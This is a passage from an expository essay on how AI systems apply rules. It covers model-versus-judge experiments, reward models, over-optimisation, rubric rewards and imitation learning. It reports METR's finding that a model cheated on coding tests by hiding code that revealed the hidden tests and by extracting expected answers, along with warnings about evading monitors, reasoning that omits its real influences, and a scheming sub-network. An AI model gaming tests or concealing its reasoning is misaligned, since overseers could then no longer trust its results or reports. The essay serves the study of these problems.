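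The researchers also varied how much five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for most of them. With more reasoning, Sonnet 5 gave the wording less weight, and the effect of breaking it fell from 79 to 69 points, whereas people who had to wait gave the wording more weight. In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, most of it concerned the wording, even when the visitor had defeated the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, and few passages mentioned the purpose. The purpose did affect the verdicts, so the written reasoning may have left out something that influenced them.

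### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Real judges apply rules to much longer cases, in which some facts may not matter. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal came from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Its four versions differed in how sympathetically the case papers portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

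Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way in the experiment, while judges had done the opposite and been influenced by how the defendant was portrayed. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge. They reported "little success" in January 2025 and "no success" in the abstract of their revised version.

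The evidence about the judges is limited. If each judge decided one version, about eight judges decided each, and comparing the sympathetic versions with the unsympathetic ones meant comparing 16 judges with 15. If sympathy made no difference and half of all judges would uphold the decision, chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 35 percentage points about once in 20 such experiments. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner himself described the effect of sympathy as marginal.

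A second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The court must choose which jurisdiction's law to apply. The paper varies where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties are, and whether the court must follow a rule or a standard. A rule might be "apply the law of the place where the accident happened", while a standard such as "apply the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute" leaves the judge more to decide.

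GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

This experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, although a judge who departs from the most obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can find the answer the law appears to require, but not how well it decides when the law requires no particular answer, because such cases have no correct answer to score against.

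### Error or judgement

The judges' departures could be mistakes, or they could reflect good judgement that a strict application of the law would miss. A Washington Post comment reprinted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* calls them evidence of either fallibility or superior wisdom, and suggests that the two may be the same thing.

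Some of the departures in the accident case were plainly errors, because misreading the facts is not an exercise of judgement. Sympathy is harder to classify as either error or judgement. Two defendants with the same legal arguments would normally expect the same result on appeal, and a judge who upheld one conviction because the defendant was unpleasant would probably not say so in her opinion.

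On the other side, Posner argues that judging has never been purely mechanical. He says law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. But this comparison alone proves little. Students may be rigid because they lack experience, or they may be following the law correctly because they have not yet picked up their elders' habits. The experienced admissions panel at St George's still marked down applicants with foreign surnames.

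Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations. Giving the same judge the same appeal twice would reveal noise, as it would with the wardens, but it would not show whether sympathy consistently sways the judge.

Comparing rules with standards is more informative. Suppose judges depart from the law in 10 per cent of cases under a clear rule and 40 per cent under a standard. If slips are equally common under both, slips explain 10 of the 40 points and discretion may explain the other 30. In the accident case, the judges did follow the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they made errors even then. This gives the discretion theory only weak support. (Standards may also be harder to apply, in which case slips would explain more of the difference.)

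Researchers could also vary what makes the defendant sympathetic. If judges are exercising judgement, they should respond more to a defendant who gave himself up than to one with a pleasant face. If both details affect them equally, it is hard to argue that they are responding to what matters.

The most direct test would be to show a judge two versions of the appeal side by side and ask whether the difference between the defendants should affect the result. If she says no, then the influence of sympathy is an error by her own standard. If she says yes and gives a reason, the disagreement between her and GPT-4o is about what the law should take into account. No measure of accuracy can settle that, because people would first have to agree on what counts as accurate. Posner and Saran similarly conclude that whether a model makes a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions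 in legal philosophy.

### Why the vignettes and the appeal point in different directions

In a short vignette about shoes, models give a rule's text and purpose much the same weight as people do, but GPT-4o decided a long appeal quite differently from judges. The appeal's length alone cannot explain this difference, because law students in the same experiment decided it much as GPT-4o did.

Nunes and colleagues compared models with members of the public recruited through a website, while the appeal study compared a model with professional judges. In both studies, the models resembled the people without judicial experience. These results don't show whether federal judges would also differ from the models on the shoes.

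The experiments also varied different things. The vignettes differ mainly in wording and purpose, and each states the purpose in a sentence. A model that responds to both will match people closely. It could ignore sympathy and still have a correlation of 0.91, because no vignette was designed to test sympathy. In the appeal, the researchers varied how the defendant was portrayed, and precedent gave the model a clear legal ground for ignoring that portrayal.

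According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner's own explanation is that AI is trained on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind their decisions. This would be another case of information missing from a record. Suppose judges are a little more lenient towards sympathetic defendants but justify every decision by precedent, and leave the sympathetic details out of their summaries of the facts. A model that copied their published opinions perfectly would learn to follow precedent and ignore sympathy, so it would be a poor copy of how they decide cases.

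GPT-4o's later training on human ratings and rewards could also explain the results, since it may have encouraged the model to follow explicit rules. Researchers could test which stage of training matters more by giving the appeal to one model before and after its later training. They could also train a model on complete case files and verdicts without the judges' opinions. If Posner is right, that model should respond to sympathy more than a model trained on the opinions would.

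Matching the judges' verdicts would still not satisfy every critic. In 2024, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman introduced the term *generative interpretation* for using language models to interpret legal texts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects that any person or computer can put words on a page, and that legitimate legal interpretation takes something more, which supporters of the method have not yet plausibly described. One candidate is Hart's idea that someone has to take responsibility for choosing how to apply the rule. Posner seems to want something similar. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he would rather have a person toss the coin when the arguments are evenly balanced, so that others can argue about the result.

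### Labels of fact and labels of violation

A model may also apply a rule badly because the people who labelled its training data were asked a different question. Asking people whether a feature is present is often cheaper than asking whether somebody broke a rule. The park office, for example, could hire students to mark which requests involve a motor, then have a program refuse those requests. But Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2023 that people label cases differently depending on which of these questions they are asked. A model trained on labels for features judges more harshly than one trained on labels for rule-breaking.

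Suppose the office has 1,000 requests, of which 200 involve a motor. The students mark all 200. Wardens who read the same requests and decide whether each one breaks the rule find only 140 violations, because they make exceptions for 60 powered wheelchairs, ambulances and gardeners' mowers. A model that copied the students' labels perfectly would refuse all 200 requests, including the 60 that the wardens would allow. That is 43 per cent more refusals than the wardens would make.

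Collecting more of the students' labels would not reveal or fix the problem, because the students answer the question about motors correctly. The office would have to show people the rule and ask whether each request breaks it. Those labels would probably cost more and contain more disagreement, since the answers would depend on how each person weighs the rule's wording against its purpose.

Training on factual labels can also make a program too lenient. A heavy handcart has no motor, but its wheels may ruin the lawn. A program trained to detect motors would let it in. The program is too harsh overall only if more requests break the rule's wording harmlessly than do harm without breaking it. In the example above, if there were more than 60 such handcarts, the program would refuse too few requests overall, while still turning away the wheelchairs.

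### What is likely and what should happen

People who use a finished model can make a similar mistake by treating its prediction of a decision as advice about what to decide, as St George's did with its admissions program.

Some legal standards make it hard to separate what people do from what they should do. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have acted, and *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites the legal scholar Kevin Tobia's view that reasonableness is "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". If most cyclists ride through the park at night without lights, their habit is evidence of what people ordinarily do, but it does not show that riding without lights is reasonable. A model that perfectly predicted ordinary behaviour would therefore supply only the statistical part of the standard.

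In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models distinguish predicting from deciding. They wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation, each with two people who have identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The researchers asked six models who was likely to get the better result and, separately, who should get it.

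In one scenario, two equally qualified technicians of different races compete for an interview. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the privileged candidate when asked who was likely to get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in answering both questions. Equal treatment is a defensible way to decide who should get the interview, but it is a poor prediction of who will if employers discriminate.

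The main score is the gap between how often a model treats the two people equally when deciding and how often it does so when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 when the instructions for deciding told it to choose one person and 0.02 when they did not. The two Claude models' rates of equal treatment therefore differ substantially between deciding and predicting, while GPT-5.5's differ little.

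The exact scores are sensitive to the question's wording. In a simpler version of the test, removing one word could shift a model's score by as much as 0.46 and change the ranking of the models, though it never changed whether an average was positive or negative. A language model (Claude Opus 4.8) classified the answers, and it agreed with a human checker on 98.8 per cent of a sample.

Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment as the right decision because the candidates' qualifications are identical. They acknowledge that some theories of fairness would favour the marginalised candidate in a tie. The score depends less on that dispute, since it measures whether a model changes its approach depending on the question.

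When the researchers forced the models to choose between identical candidates, all six tended to pick whoever came first in the text. When the researchers averaged the results over both orders, the models tended to favour the marginalised candidate. A park office that asked a model which of two equally deserving couples should get the bandstand for their wedding would therefore need to ask twice, reversing the order of the names the second time. If the answer changed, the office would have no reason from the model to prefer either couple.

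### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

When no verdict is clearly right, it may still be possible to grade the reasoning behind an answer. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, to do this. For each dilemma, professional philosophers listed weighted criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as identifying everyone affected. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion. Even the strongest models typically met only around 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

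Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote a single answer. They gave the models the philosophers' task instead and measured how much of each human rubric the model's rubric covered. The table shows some of the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
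| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the considerations the philosophers thought relevant. But the rubrics hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones, and Llama 3.1 8B covers more of these considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers score 18 points lower. This may mean that the knowledge is widespread, or that many human criteria are generic enough that any long list of moral considerations will cover them.

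The measure also leaves out any of a model's criteria that don't match the philosopher's. If a philosopher writes 20 criteria and a model writes 40, of which 17 match hers, the model scores 85 per cent whether the other 23 are valuable or trivial. Zhu and Lazar therefore counted the criteria that appeared on only one side. They took the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most ideas of their own, and compared the human rubrics with those of 11 models. Even there, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unmatched criteria as the human rubrics (5,748 against 2,542).

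A criterion counted only if both a textual similarity measure and GPT-5.4 marked it as unmatched. GPT-5.4 was one of the 11 models, and its rubrics had the highest ratio, at 4.44. Leaving them out lowers the overall ratio only to 2.1, so any bias GPT-5.4 has towards its own rubrics cannot explain most of the result. The count does not establish that the extra criteria are good, which philosophers would have to judge without knowing who wrote them.

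Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the human-written rubrics. When a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same moral point, a given answer was less likely to satisfy the human one, so part of a model's low score came from the wording. By their assessment, 44 per cent of the human rubrics did not meet MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics to meet the requirement raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

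Suppose a rubric for the park scooter request requires an answer to mention that the lake path narrows beside the boathouse. An answer that discusses danger to pedestrians in general would fail that criterion, but it would pass one that required only a discussion of safety. The general criterion is fairer to someone who could not have known which detail the author had in mind. It is also easier to satisfy, so some of the rise in scores may be due to easier criteria rather than better recognition of good reasoning.

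Human criteria are therefore a poor answer key if graders treat them as complete. An answer that omits one of the philosopher's points may have a gap, or it may cover something she overlooked instead. Replacing her rubric with a model's would not solve this, because the model's list has no more authority than hers. It might be better to pool criteria from several people and models, then have people who disagree about the case decide which to keep.

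Even an agreed list of considerations would not settle how much each should count in a particular case. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing enough to write a rubric from being able to organise considerations into a sound answer. A program could list noise, access, safety and fairness to earlier applicants for every scooter request, matching the wardens' list exactly, whether it let the rider in or turned her away.

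## Training against a learned judge when there is no score

The park office cannot write down a formula for a good decision, but its wardens can usually say which of two replies to an applicant is better. Developers of language models use choices like these to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and so supplies the missing score. They then train a policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this as a way to make a system behave as its user intends. The program still copies human judgement, but through people's evaluations instead of their actions.

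### From comparisons to a score

Suppose the office wants a program that writes a full reply to each applicant, with reasons. Training could go like this:

1. A policy cloned from old letters writes two replies to the same request.
2. A warden picks the better one.
3. After several thousand such choices, engineers train a reward model, written r, which takes a request and a reply and returns a number.
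4. The policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty for leaving the anchor policy, as in Diplomacy, keeps the replies close to ordinary letters.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

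If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the probability that the warden picks A is 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to her actual choice, so it is 0.37 if she picked A and 1.17 if she picked B. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Elo ratings in chess work much the same way on a different scale, where a lead of 200 points equals a gap of about 1.15 here.

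The gap reflects how often people prefer one reply, not how strongly they prefer it or why. If wardens choose the reply that allows the scooter 60 per cent of the time, the best-fitting gap is 0.41, whether each warden wavers or two camps disagree completely. A reward model therefore obscures disputes just as a behaviour clone does, and someone still has to decide whose ratings count.

Training against the reward model can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose wardens prefer "allow" to "refuse" in 70 per cent of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.85, and the anchor policy also allows 70 per cent of these requests. Under the formula from Diplomacy, with r in place of Q, the trained policy allows 84 per cent of them when λ is 1 and practically all of them when λ is 0.1.

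### When judging is easier than doing

The strongest results have come from training a reward model on people's comparisons and then training the policy against it, rather than fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and that the policy's practice answers add none. They examined several explanations for the two-stage method's advantage and found most support for one that applies when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce. In that case, the reward model has a fairly simple rule to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best by some simple rule.

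The park's events calendar, for example, is harder to draw up than to check. Ten weddings can be assigned to ten weekends, one per weekend, in 3,628,800 ways. Finding a good arrangement may take a clerk all afternoon, but anyone can check in a minute whether a wedding clashes with the fun run. A policy trained to copy old calendars would have to learn how to find a good arrangement, while a reward model would only need to learn what counts as a clash.

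For a single yes-or-no request, judging the possible answers is no easier than choosing one. A warden who can say whether "allow" or "refuse" is better has already decided the case. If she doesn't know whether to allow a scooter, asking her to grade the two answers will not help.

Judging an answer can even be harder than writing one when the answer may mislead the judge. Suppose one refusal letter in a pair mentions that a scooter injured a swan last spring. A warden writing her own letter would know whether that had happened, but a warden comparing 50 pairs of letters in a morning might prefer the more vivid one. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on training systems with human oversight, suggests that ratings work for a system too weak to fool the person rating it, while imitation works for one capable enough to copy that person. It adds that a real system may learn to manipulate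 people before it can imitate them.

### Choosing the best of 16

Every reward model makes errors, so searching for high-scoring answers will also turn up some that the model has scored too highly. The problem arises even in best-of-n, the simplest way to use a reward model, in which the policy writes several answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of the answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. If we choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers, its score will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 units.

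Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for half of that gain. The chosen answer is about 1.25 units better than average, and the other 1.25 units are error. A perfect judge would have picked an answer 1.77 units better than average. The selection is worth doing, but anyone who measures progress by the reward model's own scores will think it twice as effective as it is.

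In this example more selection always helps. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the best score is 4.6 units above average and its true quality 2.3. Real reward models are less forgiving. Over-optimisation means pursuing a learned score past the point where true quality starts to fall, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured when it happens. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, the researchers let one "gold" reward model stand in for the truth and optimised against proxy reward models of various sizes. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

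d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain is largest when d equals α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and has disappeared by the time d reaches 5. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for each size.

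More human comparisons also raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, some of them deliberately noisy, and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. In its fitted formula, the highest gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the formula held for larger datasets, achieving the same improvement again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion.

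### Errors with heavy tails

Stronger selection does most harm when a few answers receive scores that are far too high. Suppose the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, but the other 1%, which are of average quality, contain a phrase that inflates their scores by a large and variable amount that outweighs any difference in quality. If the program chooses from 16 answers, probably none will be inflated, and the true gain is about 1.5 units on average. With 100 answers the gain falls to 0.9, and with 500 it is about 0.02, because there is nearly always an inflated answer to choose. If the phrase were a flattering lie, strong selection would give applicants worse letters than random choice would.

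A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values are rare but still much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score while being no more useful than the policy they started from, even with a penalty for leaving the anchor. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.)

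A policy can raise its score with little penalty by occasionally giving answers that the judge grossly overrates. Suppose the chance that the judge overrates an answer by more than t units is 1/t², so it overrates one answer in 100 million by more than 10,000 units. A policy that gives such an answer 1 per cent of the time, and its usual answers otherwise, raises its average score by at least 100. Its divergence from the anchor is only about 0.13. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million units, but only once in 1,000 answers, its average score rises by at least 1,000 and the divergence falls to 0.02. The policy can therefore score ever higher while moving closer to the anchor. Its usefulness hardly changes, because almost all of its answers are the same as before.

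This is not possible when the errors are normally distributed. The probability of an error of t standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the divergence needed to exploit it grows with t² while the benefit grows only with t. Kwa and colleagues show that, for light-tailed errors like these, true usefulness keeps rising as engineers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring, but the proof describes the best possible policy under particular assumptions about the errors. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the gold score fell under heavy optimisation, which independent, normally distributed errors alone would not cause. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them.

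### Written rubrics and model judges

Training on whether an answer is correct has worked well in mathematics and programming, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that it depends on having a correct answer to check against. A warden who says only "this letter is better" gives a program little idea of what she liked, so engineers have started to split the judgement into written criteria.

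A rubric for the park's refusal letters might require the letter to name the rule (weight 2), deal with any need for access (3), explain how to appeal (2) and be polite (1). A letter that does everything except explain how to appeal earns 6 of the 8 points and scores 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that training on correct answers is a special case of this method, in which the only criterion, with weight 1, is that the output matches the answer key.

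A language model can check each criterion, and a training method called GRPO can then use the scores. GRPO samples several answers to the same question from the policy and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If four letters score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the last becomes more probable and the first less probable. If all four score 0.75, the policy learns nothing from them, so a rubric that gives every answer the same score is useless for GRPO even if its criteria are sound.

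*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this work. One system, QuRL, uses material on the web to write a separate rubric for each open-ended question. Another was trained on answer keys for closed problems and rubrics for open ones, and did better with both than with either alone. Rubrics have also helped in mathematics, where they can penalise an invalid step in an argument that still reaches the right answer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, apply the idea to agents, with guidance from subject experts. A dense reward gives feedback at many points during a task instead of only at the end.

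How far we can trust a rubric depends partly on whether people agree with the model that applies it. Two studies described earlier compared a language model's grades with people's judgements, though neither used the grades for training. People agreed with the model 98.8 per cent of the time on which of two people an answer favoured, but only about 70 per cent of the time on whether a stated rule followed from the café's hidden norm. The second task requires more interpretation, as do many criteria that matter in advice or policy.

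People also disagree, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. In the toxicity ratings used for jury learning, two raters gave the same verdict on a comment 64.1 per cent of the time. Suppose the same share p of raters calls each comment toxic. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.641 when p is about 0.77. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would match an individual rater 77 per cent of the time. If some comments divide people more than others, the limit is lower, and it can fall to 64 per cent. More ratings would not lift a judge above this limit, but a policy could keep raising its score from the judge long after it had learned all it could from that score about people's views.

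The wording of the criteria also affects what a policy learns. Zhu and Lazar found that models score higher when overly specific criteria are made more general, so a policy trained on the specific ones could presumably gain points by learning which details the people who wrote them tended to mention. Similarly, a park program trained on the criterion "deals with any need for access" might learn to add a sentence about access to every refusal. As with a warden's written reasons, what the sentence mentions may not have influenced the decision.

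### Cheating on coded tests

A program can find ways to pass a coded test without doing the task, even though it can't sway the test with flattery as it could a learned judge. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

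| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Its tasks are unreliable for horizons as long as 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest informative tasks. It also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions because of their review.)

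The tests could show whether the code passed, but somebody still had to decide whether the model had passed them legitimately. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park raises a similar problem. A rule against "exploiting bugs" has clear cases, such as reading the answer, and probably some unclear ones, such as guessing from an error message what a test checks.

These were tests of a finished model, so they do not show what in its training led it to cheat. If engineers used such tests as a training reward, however, every undetected trick would earn full marks. Adding a monitor might not help, since training could also favour tricks that the monitor misses. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal what it is doing. It also warns that a future model showing far fewer signs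 of misconduct might have learned to evade detection.

### Learning from consequences instead of opinions

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think the trouble with learned judges is that people rate an answer without seeing what follows from it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they call this "human prejudgement" and argue that a program trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters would undervalue. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material.

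Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, which a proof system could check. They also argue that a program that imitates people copies their errors. A program trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it.

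One objection is that a single measured quantity makes a poor goal. Tay, for example, was very good at engaging people on Twitter, but the results were bad. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes, profit and visits, which face the same objection. They answer that a neural network could select and combine signals according to what the user wants, and that feedback on the user's satisfaction could be used to correct it over time. For example, the reward might be based on exam results for someone who wants to learn Spanish, and on sleep and steps for someone who wants to be fitter.

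They allow human opinion in these rewards, provided that people give it after experiencing the result. A person who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Such feedback would help the park office, because walkers who had shared the lake path with scooters for a month could report what it was like, and some might change their minds. It would settle disputes that rest on wrong predictions.

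The proposal would not settle how much a walker's peace should count against a commuter's time. It works best for an assistant with one user, whose satisfaction can reasonably be the final test. A park has thousands of users, and a reward network that combined their satisfaction would need weights that no measurement of the park can supply.

Consequences are also hard to observe when a decision excludes someone. St George's could have rewarded its admissions program for choosing applicants who later did well in their exams, which might have revealed that the panel undervalued applicants with foreign surnames. But only admitted students sit the exams, so the program would have had to admit some applicants whom the panel would have rejected.

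Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. Sequoia Capital, one of its backers, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is scaling up reinforcement learning without any human data. Success in science, where experiments can correct a theory, may be weak evidence that the approach can learn norms. The Diplomacy program DORA also learned without human data, and its strong play among copies of itself did not transfer to games with people.

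### Staying close to what people would do

Cohen and Hutter think that staying close to human conduct, which Silver and Sutton want to move beyond, is a source of safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they defend the narrow claim that an advanced program trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so better imitation should make such behaviour less likely.

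A program trained on rewards might understand what people want and still do something else, because it chooses actions by how much reward they bring. An imitator is trained to do what a person would do, so if it understands what that is, it has what it needs to meet its training objective.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments against their claim. One is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the simpler idea and pursue the goal by extreme means. They answer that the training data would contradict the simpler idea, since even very thorough human work looks nothing like seizing every available resource, and a program able to take over the world should be able to detect that difference.

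A critic could answer that neural networks do not compare finished theories in this way. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits within which people plan, and it could be dangerous in the meantime. How likely this is depends on how networks learn, which the argument about ideal imitators does not settle.

In another of the six arguments, part of the network has its own aims and imitates people during training only so that it can pursue them later. Cohen and Hutter reply that throughout training this part would only approve the work of another part that predicts human behaviour. A fixed connection could do the same, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with something more useful. They acknowledge that their reply is not conclusive.

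Even if all six points are right, the conclusion covers few systems in use. Language models receive further training on ratings and rewards, and the agents that METR tested were not pure imitators. Avoiding extinction is also a very low standard for a program that makes ordinary decisions, since a program can meet it and still decide badly, as the St George's program did.

### The robot that copies only failures

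Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human comparisons, sees the appeal of a program that never does anything its user wouldn't do. In *Against mimicry*, he argues that imitation guarantees this only when the program can copy its user exactly, and he expects that it usually can't.

He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, while it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

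The penalty used in Diplomacy gives this result. The person never stacks slowly, so any policy that sometimes does has an infinite divergence from hers, while a policy that always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3. The behaviour-cloning loss also favours failing over stacking slowly, because it rewards only what the person did, and she sometimes failed but never stacked slowly.

Engineers could measure closeness differently, so that a slow stack counts as nearly the same as a fast one. This should work for blocks, whose final positions they can compare. It is much harder for a letter or a legal opinion, where a small change in wording can reverse the meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A better predictor would gradually close gaps caused by a lack of data, but it would not help a robot whose arm is too slow.

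Similar mismatches could lead a copy to start things it cannot follow through on. Suppose a warden sometimes allows scooters for a trial week because she walks the lake path every morning and can end the trial if it goes badly. A program that copies her permissions will start just as many trials, but it cannot walk the path to see how they are going. Each decision looks like one of hers, but she would not have allowed the trial if she couldn't check on it.

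Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a score, either by inferring what the person was trying to achieve or by having someone rate how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Both methods bring back problems that imitation was supposed to avoid. A person's actions alone do not reveal what they want, and the robot may learn to exploit whoever rates it.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* therefore proposes changing the demonstration. The person performs the task in a way the machine can copy, so she stacks the blocks in ten seconds. A second program tries to tell her attempts from the machine's, while she and the machine both try to make their attempts indistinguishable. She must always complete the task, so the two cannot match by both failing. Nobody has to define success formally, but the second program must be able to learn to recognise it.

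In the park office, the warden would decide from the form alone, as the program must, and ask in writing for anything else she needs. Like the blindfolded demonstrators, she would then leave a record of how to find things out. The method fails if there is no way of doing the task that both the person and the machine can manage. The essay's example is a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl, so neither can copy how the other moves. The method may fail in the same way if the warden can judge a strange vehicle only by going out to look at it, because the program can only read forms.
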